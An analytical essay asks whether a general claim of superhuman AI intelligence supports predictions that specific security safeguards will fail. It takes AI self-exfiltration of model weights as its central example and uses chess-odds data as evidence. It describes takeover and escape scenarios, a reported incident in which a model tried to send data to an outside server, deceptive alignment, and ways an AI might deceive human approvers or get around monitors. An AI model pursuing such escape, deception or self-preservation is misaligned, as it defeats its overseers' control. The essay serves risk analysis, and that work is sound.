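# From "Smarter Than Humans" to "This Safeguard Will Fail": Whether the Inference Holds, and How to Plan Without Knowing the Threshold

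## What the argument says and which steps it leaves out

People who write about the security of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the general claim that some future system will be more intelligent than humans. From this they predict a specific event, such as an intruder taking control of a company's network, a persuasive machine manipulating an official, or a model escaping from the computers its developer runs it on. Researchers, companies and governments rely on such inferences when they decide how much protection a future system will need.

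One example is the claim that a system smarter than any human would steal its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell such a story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Kraus (2025) summarises it in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a superhuman AI gets past its guardrails, secretly steals its weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic.

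### The missing premises

The claim about weights joins a statement about a mind to a statement about a file. To get from one to the other we need bridging premises, that is, further claims that connect general capability to a specific security outcome (a particular event at a particular asset). For the theft of weights there are at least six:

1. Task: the system is better than the people guarding the weights at the actual work of finding the file, copying it and sending it out.
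2. Access: it has the tools, permissions, network connection and time that the work requires.
3. Disposition: it would try.
4. Safeguard: the strength of the protection depends on out-thinking someone.
5. Defenders: nobody notices the theft, or nobody can stop it or recover in time.
6. Harm: the breach leads to the harm claimed, which for stolen weights means at least that the copy finds hardware to run on and does damage there.

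People who make the argument may reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get itself access, defeat the safeguard and deceive the defenders, so that the later premises follow from the first. Some of them may follow, but each has to be shown separately, because one premise can be true while another is false. This happened in a small incident in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the model's written reasoning ruled out external tools, and the model then tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing. Sending a file requires little intelligence, and the request failed only because the test environment had no internet connection.

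The same incident shows how hard it is to establish the disposition premise. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to the company's own cloud. If so, the attempt served no aim of the model's.

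It helps to assess the safeguard premise by asking how much room a task leaves for performance above the human level. Grace (2022) calls this headroom in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). Tic-tac-toe has none, since a careful human already plays it perfectly. Contests won by outperforming an opponent may have a great deal. A staff member who approves or refuses a model's requests is in such a contest, and a cleverer model may well win it. A server without an outgoing connection presents no opponent to outwit. The two kinds of safeguard are not fully separate, however, because someone chose to leave the connection out, and a persuasive system might talk that person into adding it.

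Kraus questions the last two premises. In the book's story, intelligence agencies notice the AI's cyberattacks but blame human hackers every time, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that has already had AI systems nearly as capable, and points out that cheaper models could continuously review a suspect system's memory and outputs.

If each of the six premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the probability is below 2 per cent. But these figures apply to one attempt by one route, and a real attacker may make many attempts by many routes. Cohere put the unwanted behaviour at fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, and then calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see as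 many as 100 attempts. The number of premises is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is improbable, though it is a reason to examine each premise.

### Capability, access, disposition and power

Capability here means what a system can do on a specified kind of task with specified tools, time and access. Access means the tools, accounts and connections the system actually has. Disposition is what it tends to do with them. Power is the ability to change the outside world, and it depends on access and resources as well as capability.

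Companies already manage capability and access separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification programme. Users can do different things with each product, although both have the same underlying abilities.

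### Smarter than whom, and at what

"Superhuman" means better than humans at something, so a claim that uses the word needs to specify which humans and which tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Kraus, describe superintelligence both as "smarter than humanity collectively" and as exceeding "every human at almost every mental task". A system could meet the second description but fall far short of the first. Grace takes "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and argues that we should not expect such a system to match what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability. She adds that people also become more capable as they acquire better tools, including AI tools. For the theft of weights, the relevant comparison is with a security team using monitoring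 software rather than with any individual human.

On some tasks, all humans together can do no more than the best human can alone. Grace's example is a scale of mathematical problems on which several people can solve a 9 and nobody can solve a 10. The first machine to solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it is also better than all of humanity together. Finding one obscure flaw in a program may be such a task, though keeping an intrusion hidden for a month from a staffed security team probably is not.

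Whether an AI is "smarter than a human" depends as much on the skill as on the human. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compares AI models with tiers of human ability, skill by skill. It estimates that the models are ahead of average humans but behind experts on fluid intelligence (roughly, reasoning about unfamiliar problems). On agentic work, where a system carries out a long task by taking actions, the leading models were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist in summer 2026.

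### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a shift of meaning in the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

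Müller and Cannon take the premise about control to be about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They take orthogonality to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a fixed goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid. If it keeps one meaning, they argue, one of the premises is false. Orthogonality fails if the word means general intelligence, because a generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. If it means instrumental intelligence, the premise about control fails, because a purely instrumental chess program never considers anything beyond the board and so threatens nobody. The program becomes dangerous only once it can consider its electricity supply and its opponents'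 psychology, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that can widen its view that far would not also ask whether chess matters.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can consider adopting another goal, but the only standard it has for judging the change is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer of them, so the system reflects and keeps its goal. This is a good answer to the charge that reflection would lead the system to revise its goal, although Häggström leaves some issues open in case there are objective moral truths for a very intelligent system to find.

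The dispute matters less for stolen weights than for extinction, since an AI needs only instrumental skill to steal its weights, and Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage. It does bear on the disposition premise. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only that a system with almost any goal is possible, not that the systems companies train are likely to have goals that theft would serve. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to the habit of inferring that likelihood from the possibility. The usual way to support the inference is to add the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a sufficiently intelligent system will seek self-preservation and resources almost regardless of its final goal. A hidden copy of its own weights would plainly help a system preserve itself. Grace doubts that the thesis extends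 beyond systems that pursue a goal consistently, since a system can tend to bring something about without taking every effective opportunity to do so.

Defining intelligence as success in reaching goals raises a further difficulty. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The example is somewhat unfair, because the definition that Müller and Cannon quote from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter refers to goals "in a wide range of environments", and Stalin had the apparatus of one particular state. But the fuller definition creates a problem for the argument about weights, because a security prediction concerns only the environment where the developer keeps them, and success across many environments does not guarantee success in that one.

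### Why one overall score settles little

The same problem affects attempts to measure intelligence with one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Each benchmark has its own difficulty *d* and slope *a*, and a model with index *C* should score about 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*))) on it. Turning an index value into a chance of success at a task therefore requires that task's difficulty and slope, which Epoch infers from the results of many models on the same test. No such public record exists for copying weights out of a particular company's data centre.

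The index is informative because a model that ranks high on one benchmark tends to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* covers 17 benchmarks and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. The correlation is nearly as high across subject categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor accounts for only about half the variance in scores. A second, weaker pattern, of borderline statistical significance, distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models show it most strongly.

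Nobody has established why the scores rise together. If one underlying ability drives them, a gain in the index should also appear on tasks no one has tested. It might not if developers are simply working on every popular skill at once. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still listed this as an open question in August.

Even a score for cybersecurity alone covers several abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting a known one. On an index made mostly of exploitation tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It was unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. An AI trying to take its own weights might need both abilities, and would also need to move a very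 large file without being noticed.

### Threat models and capability thresholds

A threat model describes the asset, the attacker, the attacker's means, the possible routes of attack, and anything the writer excludes. For the claim about weights, the asset might be the weights file on the developer's servers, and the attacker might be the model itself while it works as a coding assistant. Its means might be an ordinary engineer's permissions for eight hours. The routes might include a flaw in the storage software and a colleague who approves requests without reading them, and the writer might exclude help from a foreign intelligence service. These details make "the safeguard will fail" a testable claim. They also change the answer. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* notes that finding and exploiting flaws in a web application whose workings the attacker cannot see differs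 significantly from doing so on a workstation with known software.

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are required. For cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it more loosely as the point at which a model's capabilities may warrant further assessment, enhanced safeguards or both. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a specific measure if testers find a specific capability. Such a promise depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, because testers who make too little effort can miss a capability the model has.

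A threshold need not be a number. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its latest model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher result would have triggered it. Such thresholds concern the task premise far more than the other premises, and a model can pass one without any change in access or defenders. Planners who have to choose safeguards before anyone can locate the threshold may be in deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes.

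### Four positions and three questions

Yudkowsky and those who agree with him hold that a large enough advantage in intelligence lets us predict who will win even though we cannot predict the moves. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they say depends on access that people can grant or withhold. Many security engineers think a verdict on a safeguard means little until someone has specified the attacker, the asset and the route of attack, for example in an attack tree, which breaks the attacker's goal into steps joined by "and" or "or". Advocates of formal verification rely on mathematical proof, which rules out a stated kind of failure for every attacker, however intelligent, if the real system matches the proof's assumptions.

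Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact:

- Does general capability carry over to particular security tasks?
- Can limits on access, together with active defenders, outweigh a more capable attacker?
- Can anyone recognise a dangerous threshold before a system crosses it?

All three questions remain open even if a planner grants the disposition premise and assumes that the system would try to defeat the safeguard. Security engineers ordinarily make the same assumption about a human intruder.

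## The case that greater intelligence is enough to predict the winner

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody can say exactly how a superintelligent system would get past the people guarding it, but they are confident that it would. They explain why with a chess example on their book's website, under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess engines, because anyone who could would play at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of an AI that steers events in the real world, whose actions would become harder to predict as it got smarter, while its ability to achieve its goals would become easier to predict.

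In the book they apply this to a conflict between one such system and all of humanity. Kraus reports that they compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. The machine could use science that humans have not yet discovered. The switches in its chips work far faster than neurons fire, so it might think thousands of times faster than a person, and it could copy itself in minutes. Bostrom cites the precedent of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could put us in the same position.

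Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar forecast by asking what control would require. His *Control Inversion* (2025) counts a system as under meaningful human control only if people can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. If the system opposes its owners, Aguirre thinks they will lose to a faster and better strategist, whatever constraints they first place on it. Even if it shares their aims, they cannot keep up with it. He imagines a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. While she spends an afternoon on a decision, five working weeks pass at the company, and the question may well have changed. He adds that competition and commercial pressure push developers to delegate more and more to the system anyway.

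Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, offers a response to Grace's point that a society can do what no individual can. He expects superintelligent systems to form larger and more effective groups than humans do. If so, they would have the advantage even over a whole security team.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A person can be sure who will win a chess game but unsure of every move, even though the moves determine the result. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, explains how this is possible. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. An editor rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story.

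The explanation uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Suppose that on each turn you assign a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5 per cent, and over many turns your probabilities will be accurate. A second, imaginary player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

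The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue appears when one of them makes a move you thought unlikely. Deep Blue chose the move because its search rated it above all the others, so the move is probably better than you realised, and you should lower your estimate of your chances. RandomBlue chose it at random, and your chances have improved. Since nobody can work through all the possible games, knowing how Deep Blue selects its moves gives you information that your move-by-move probabilities do not contain.

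This argument is sound, and it refutes the view that we can know nothing about agents smarter than ourselves. But it depends on knowing what the agent is trying to do and that it is good at doing it. IBM's programmers knew both about Deep Blue. In the Cohere incident, nobody knew whether the Alibaba model was trying to do anything, so the same odd behaviour could be read as clever or random. Arbital's page replies that we can sometimes recognise competence without knowing the goal. If we found a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could tell that its makers were skilled at moving materials and power around, even if we had no idea what it was for. But we can't inspect a future system as we could that machine, so a forecast about it has to assume both its competence and its aim.

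### Options that nobody can list

Vingean uncertainty concerns which option an agent will choose, but we may also not know what its options are. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, since the novice knows it will not reach out and tip the board over. The wider world is the domain that matters for AI safety.

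There is also a strong form, in which the agent wins by a method we would not recognise as a winning one even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a drawing of an air conditioner shown to people in the eleventh century. They might think of cooling a house with river water, but they would not understand the drawing because they don't know the facts about nature that explain why the device works.

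Yudkowsky then argues that real environments are too rich to close off. Even a program confined to a simple game runs on a physical computer in a complicated world. He suggests it might switch its transistors so that they act as a radio, use the radio to get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Similarly, a developer guarding a file of weights can list only the routes to the file that it has thought of, and there may be others.

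It is fair to warn that the list may be incomplete, but that doesn't show that the missing entries include a workable route. Surprising behaviour doesn't show superior ability either. Yudkowsky himself points out that an AI can surprise us by searching unfamiliar possibilities while being less competent than we are overall.

Chess provides some evidence against the strong form. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind revealed in 2017, learned the game without any human examples. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that it rediscovered openings people had played for hundreds of years, and that experts could understand most of its moves, including many strange ones once they had played out a few variations. The essay expects the same of inventions, because conservation of energy and the rest of known physics will constrain a superintelligence too. This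 is reassuring about subjects people already understand well. But in the air-conditioner case the missing knowledge was physics itself, and neither that case nor chess shows how much unknown behaviour is left in a particular computer's hardware.

### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure superiority with the Elo rating, and the formula behind it shows how a difference in skill becomes a prediction. If the stronger player's rating exceeds the weaker player's by *D* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

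E = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. With equal ratings, *D* is 0 and E is 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. A gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies by ten the ratio between the two players' expected scores. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. The gap of 818 points means that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would take about one point from a hundred games, and would probably do it with two draws.

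Few forecasts about people are this reliable, so Yudkowsky and Soares understandably begin with Stockfish. But the formula depends on four conditions, and a break-in may not meet any of them.

The two sides have to be playing the game in which they earned their ratings, and they have to have earned them against the same pool of players. The same program's rating can differ by hundreds of points between pools. From one set of fast games, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by the open-source chess engine project Leela Chess Zero, estimates a program's strength at about 2582 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and about 3036 on that of the website Chess.com.

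The two sides also have to start from equal positions, but a developer and an AI that works on its servers don't, because the developer chose the building, the computers and the permissions.

The score is an average over many games, and a security team may need to win every one. If there are no draws, a team rated 400 points above an attacker wins any one game with probability 0.91, but ten in a row with probability 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.39. A weaker attacker who can keep trying, whether a person or a machine, is therefore more dangerous than you would expect from the rating gap.

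Finally, somebody has to have measured the gap. Chess ratings are based on games the players have played. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems and security teams, and a general index of AI capability, like the Epoch index discussed earlier, does not convert into one.

Chess also shows that an average can hide a weakness. The essay on Stockfish shows a position in which White's extra pieces are useless because Black's men form a barrier and Black can keep moving his king indefinitely. A beginner can see that the game is drawn, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until it searches far enough ahead for the rule that ends such games to apply. The essay concludes that an AI could defeat humanity while still failing at some things people find easy, which is right as a point about averages.

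### Chess at odds

Of these conditions, chess lets us test only the equal start. Aguirre's claim that people lose no matter what constraints they start with concerns unequal starts. Chess players have long played games with unequal starts by having the stronger side give odds, which means playing without one or more of its pieces.

The essay on forecasting superintelligence used chess handicaps to argue that AlphaZero was superhuman only from equal positions. It put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points. By this reckoning, AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. Under the Elo formula, a grandmaster with that 1000-point advantage would average 0.997 points per game.

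Contributors to Leela Chess Zero have since trained and tuned versions of their engine to play at odds, and many strong players have played against them. The scores below come from the project's reports and from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), in which Blass and others discussed the results with Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the programs. In the clock column, 3'+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. "Queen for knight" means Leela plays without its queen and the human without one knight.

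| Leela gives | Clock for the human | Human opponents | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1'+0" | Players above 3000 on the Lichess website's scale for one-minute games | 363 of 446 |
| Queen for knight | 3'+1" | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 14 of 34 |
| Rook | 3'+2" in most games | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 90'+30" | 17 players in Jerusalem, average FIDE rating 2166 | 22 of 31 |
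| Knight | 3'+2" | Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world | 8.5 of 9 |
| Knight | 60'+30" | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 3.5 of 8 |

The forecast about the queen failed in one-minute games. Leela scored 81 per cent without its queen against some of the best fast players on the site, when the forecast was that it would score almost nothing. The forecast does better in longer games. Kaufman found that the best players come out ahead at queen odds once they have a second minute, or one extra second per move. By December 2025, a human needed to be close to the level of an international master, one title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz (a few minutes a side). A grandmaster would still be the favourite, but far from certain to win easily.

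The careful sceptic's forecast considerably underestimated how much missing material skill could make up for, mainly because it overestimated the handicap from each missing piece. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that playing without one point of material, roughly a pawn, is a handicap of about 70 rating points for its program. At that rate, playing without a queen is a handicap of around 630 rating points, while the forecast had assumed about 2000.

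Time controls change the results almost as much as piece odds do. Caruana managed one draw in nine blitz games at knight odds, while Benjamin, rated 2473, far below Caruana, won a match at the same odds with an hour plus thirty seconds a move. At rook odds, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares blitz games against top grandmasters with the slow games in Jerusalem and finds a difference of about 600 points in Leela's performance. Even in those slow games, no human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as Stockfish judged it, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The samples are small, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers or younger, whose official ratings probably lagged behind their strength, so Leela's true level there may have been somewhat higher.

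General chess strength was not enough to achieve this. When the developers first tried ordinary Leela networks with several pieces missing, their play quickly got worse, and a network without its bishops tended to play as if they were still on the board. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, rated about 2100 on Lichess, reports beating the ordinary Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt. Training for odds games helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) recounts two earlier matches at knight odds with fast clocks. In March 2024, David Navara beat an ordinary network by six wins to two, with two draws. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, won one game against a specialised network, lost six and drew seven.

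In the same forum thread, Kaufman (2025) explained that searching more deeply makes the engine worse at odds games. It evaluates every move as losing, then picks the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. With a shallower search, it keeps choosing moves that are objectively bad but likely to confuse a human. The developers therefore limited it to 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, which takes about one second, and to only 800 at queen odds. They tested it against engines trained to play like human grandmasters. So Leela overcame the missing pieces by exploiting the way people make mistakes, and a participant in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* suspects that it would do much less well against another engine. If that carries over to security, skill can make up for a poor starting position more easily against a staff member who approves requests in a hurry than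 against an automatic rule that makes no human mistakes.

The results support Yudkowsky and Soares in that people underestimated what a superhuman player could do from a bad start. They count against the broader claim because starting constraints did matter, and people won when they had enough material and time. The amount of material they needed kept changing. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) predicted that its rook-odds program would perform at a FIDE rating of 2300 to 2500 in rapid games. By the end of 2025, the developers estimated that it would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 in classical games, where humans have far longer to think. The odds programs had played more than a million games by then, whereas a developer protecting its weights has no such series of games to learn from.

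Defenders of the argument may reply that chess shows only a lower limit on the advantage greater intelligence gives, because a real superintelligence could leave the board, bribe the referee or change the rules. It could, but the people on the other side can also act outside the game, by refusing to play or by taking away more of its pieces before the game begins.

### Where the best play is already known

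The argument's own supporters acknowledge an exception. According to Arbital, Vingean unpredictability can break down in a domain that is extremely simple and sufficiently closed, because we may already know the best play. Tic-tac-toe, Grace's example of a game without headroom, is such a domain. Even a perfect machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Extra intelligence may also gain little in a domain too chaotic for anyone to forecast.

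The barrier that Stockfish misjudged suggests that the exception covers more than tic-tac-toe. Chess is too complex for anyone to play perfectly, but it contains positions where a beginner can hold a draw against any opponent. These positions are fairly rare, and a player still has to reach one. A security engineer has an easier task because she can set up the position before she faces an opponent, for example by leaving a server without an outgoing connection.

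Yudkowsky accepts the tic-tac-toe result only "so long as" the machine cannot do something like turn its transistors into a radio. Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, through formally verified systems built with extreme care and made more capable gradually, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies work now. Neither denies that closed domains exist, but they doubt that developers will build them, or that a domain that looks closed on paper will be closed in practice. These are engineering questions that someone can investigate one safeguard at a time.

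### Designing for unlimited ability

Yudkowsky's side concludes that if we cannot say what a smarter agent is unable to do, designers should not let its safety depend on our guesses. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks the designer to suppose that the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the program would then do harm, the designer should treat that as a bug now, however unlikely such a gain in ability is. The page compares this to rocket code that would crash when four planets line up. NASA would not keep the code just because no such alignment is due for a century.

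Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. This assumes no gain will come faster than a person can react. A design that follows the rule has the AI itself detect the gain and pause until someone has checked it. Similarly, a system limited to kinds of plans its users have approved does not become dangerous when thousands of new options open up, whereas a system with a list of forbidden plans might.

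*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a paper that looks for limits to containment in the theory of computation, summarises Bostrom's classification of control methods. Some methods limit what the AI can do, by boxing it in, running it on inferior hardware or shutting it down when it becomes too dangerous. Others shape what it is disposed to do, for instance by teaching it to keep within certain bounds. Only the methods that shape disposition can pass the omnipotence test, since an all-powerful system could overcome any limit on what it can do. In terms of the six premises, the test implies that designers should work on disposition and stop relying on access, safeguards and defenders.

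This is sensible advice for someone designing an AI, because a program that looks for ways to harm its owners is a bad program even if it finds none. It is much less useful to someone protecting an existing system. An unlimited attacker defeats a locked door, a missing network cable and a tired guard alike, so all three get the same result on the test, which is no help in deciding which to pay for. Arbital's page does allow such measures as a second line of defence, such as a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) around a computer whose AI is not supposed to want to communicate anyway. But it judges them by whether they would hold against "realistic amounts of power", and deciding what is realistic requires the estimates of capability that the test was meant to do without.

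A commenter on the page raised a related objection about AI systems made of several parts. He thought it was very ambitious to ask that a system stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He was not very worried about a design failing at some enormous difference in ability, provided its designers could say fairly precisely how small a difference was safe. The reply was that a well-designed system would notice one part getting too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. That is good advice too, but someone still has to set the threshold for "too far".

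### What the forecast covers

The argument supports the expectation that a system will win, even though we cannot say how, if it is trying to win, its advantage in the relevant skill is large compared with its handicap, and the contest is open, meaning that nobody has worked out the best reply to every move. Yudkowsky and Soares need little more than this for their main conclusion, because if humanity loses, it hardly matters to them whether the decisive step was a stolen file, a bribed technician or something nobody has thought of.

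The same reasoning gives little support to the claim that a particular safeguard will fail, because of Vingean uncertainty itself. Stealing the weights is a move, and so is deceiving the member of staff who approves requests. Someone who says that a smarter system will get through this safeguard, rather than around it, is predicting the moves of a player whose moves she has said she cannot predict. A supporter could answer that some moves are predictable because they serve almost any goal, as the alien machine's pipes and cables did, and that making a hidden copy of oneself is one of them. But this implies only that the system will probably try to get a copy somewhere. It might do so through a flaw in the storage software, through an employee, or from a partner company that holds the weights legitimately, and in the last case it would never attack the developer's own safeguards.

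We can't get a date from the argument either. For that, we would need to know the size of the advantage and the size of the handicap in the same units, and how fast each is changing. The Leela developers could measure all three, in a game with fixed rules and on their own computers, and the results still exceeded their expectations. In March 2025 Kaufman wrote that they kept passing what they had thought were the limits.

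## The case that power depends on access, not intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they argue, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, and that people largely decide how much power it gets.

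"AI as Normal Technology" counts even transformative technologies such as electricity as normal. Electricity transformed the economy but did little for productivity in the first forty years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before the new motors paid off. The paper predicts that AI will also take decades to spread, which would give companies and governments many chances to decide what each system may do.

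### Blocking the step from capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor find "intelligence" too vague to reason with, so they ask about power instead. People today have much the same brains and bodies as their prehistoric ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. The fear about AI then becomes that growing capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that this power will lead to people losing control.

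People can try to prevent the loss of control by keeping power away from very capable systems or through alignment, which here means making sure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power away from such a system, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from alignment and would instead stop systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Of the six premises behind the claim about stolen weights, they would attack the ones about access, safeguards and defenders. Under Arbital's omnipotence test, designers should not count on any of these.

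They distrust alignment mainly because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. Suppose an attacker asks a model for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The same text could be used for marketing or fraud. It becomes part of an attack only when the attacker's own software combines it with stolen passwords and details from social media. A model could judge better if it knew more about its users, but its developer would then have to give it more private data, which would make the system less secure.

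This is convincing about people who misuse AI, but it applies less to a model that copies its own weights, because nobody needs hidden context to recognise that as theft. For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations don't let a system make important decisions until it has performed reliably on minor tasks. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

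A system might, however, behave well only until it had enough power to act otherwise, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to detect deception, and adding protections outside the model. This requires detection to keep up with deception, and they give reasons to hope that it will but no measurements.

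### Comparing AI with people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. They see speed as the main human limitation. Speed is decisive in chess, where a human with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the whole.

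This is a fair way to describe a security team, which will certainly use AI. But if "people with AI" includes people who approve whatever the machine proposes, no improvement in AI could put it ahead of them. Chess has already reached the point where the human only approves the machine's choices. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), could find no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would add nothing. If a security team suspects the most capable system available, it must also rely on either a weaker model or a copy of the system it suspects.

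Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could show their view of human ability to be wrong:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools.
- AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

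They base both on irreducible error, the error that remains however skilled the performer is, because the events are partly random. They think trained humans are already close to that minimum error.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for the best possible forecasting scores, so there is no reason to think humans have reached them. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability does not depend only on biology and that the limit itself can move. Better polling, for example, improves everyone's forecasts. They doubt that huge amounts of computation help with forecasting as they do with chess. They think a trained team with simple tools can get nearly all the achievable accuracy.

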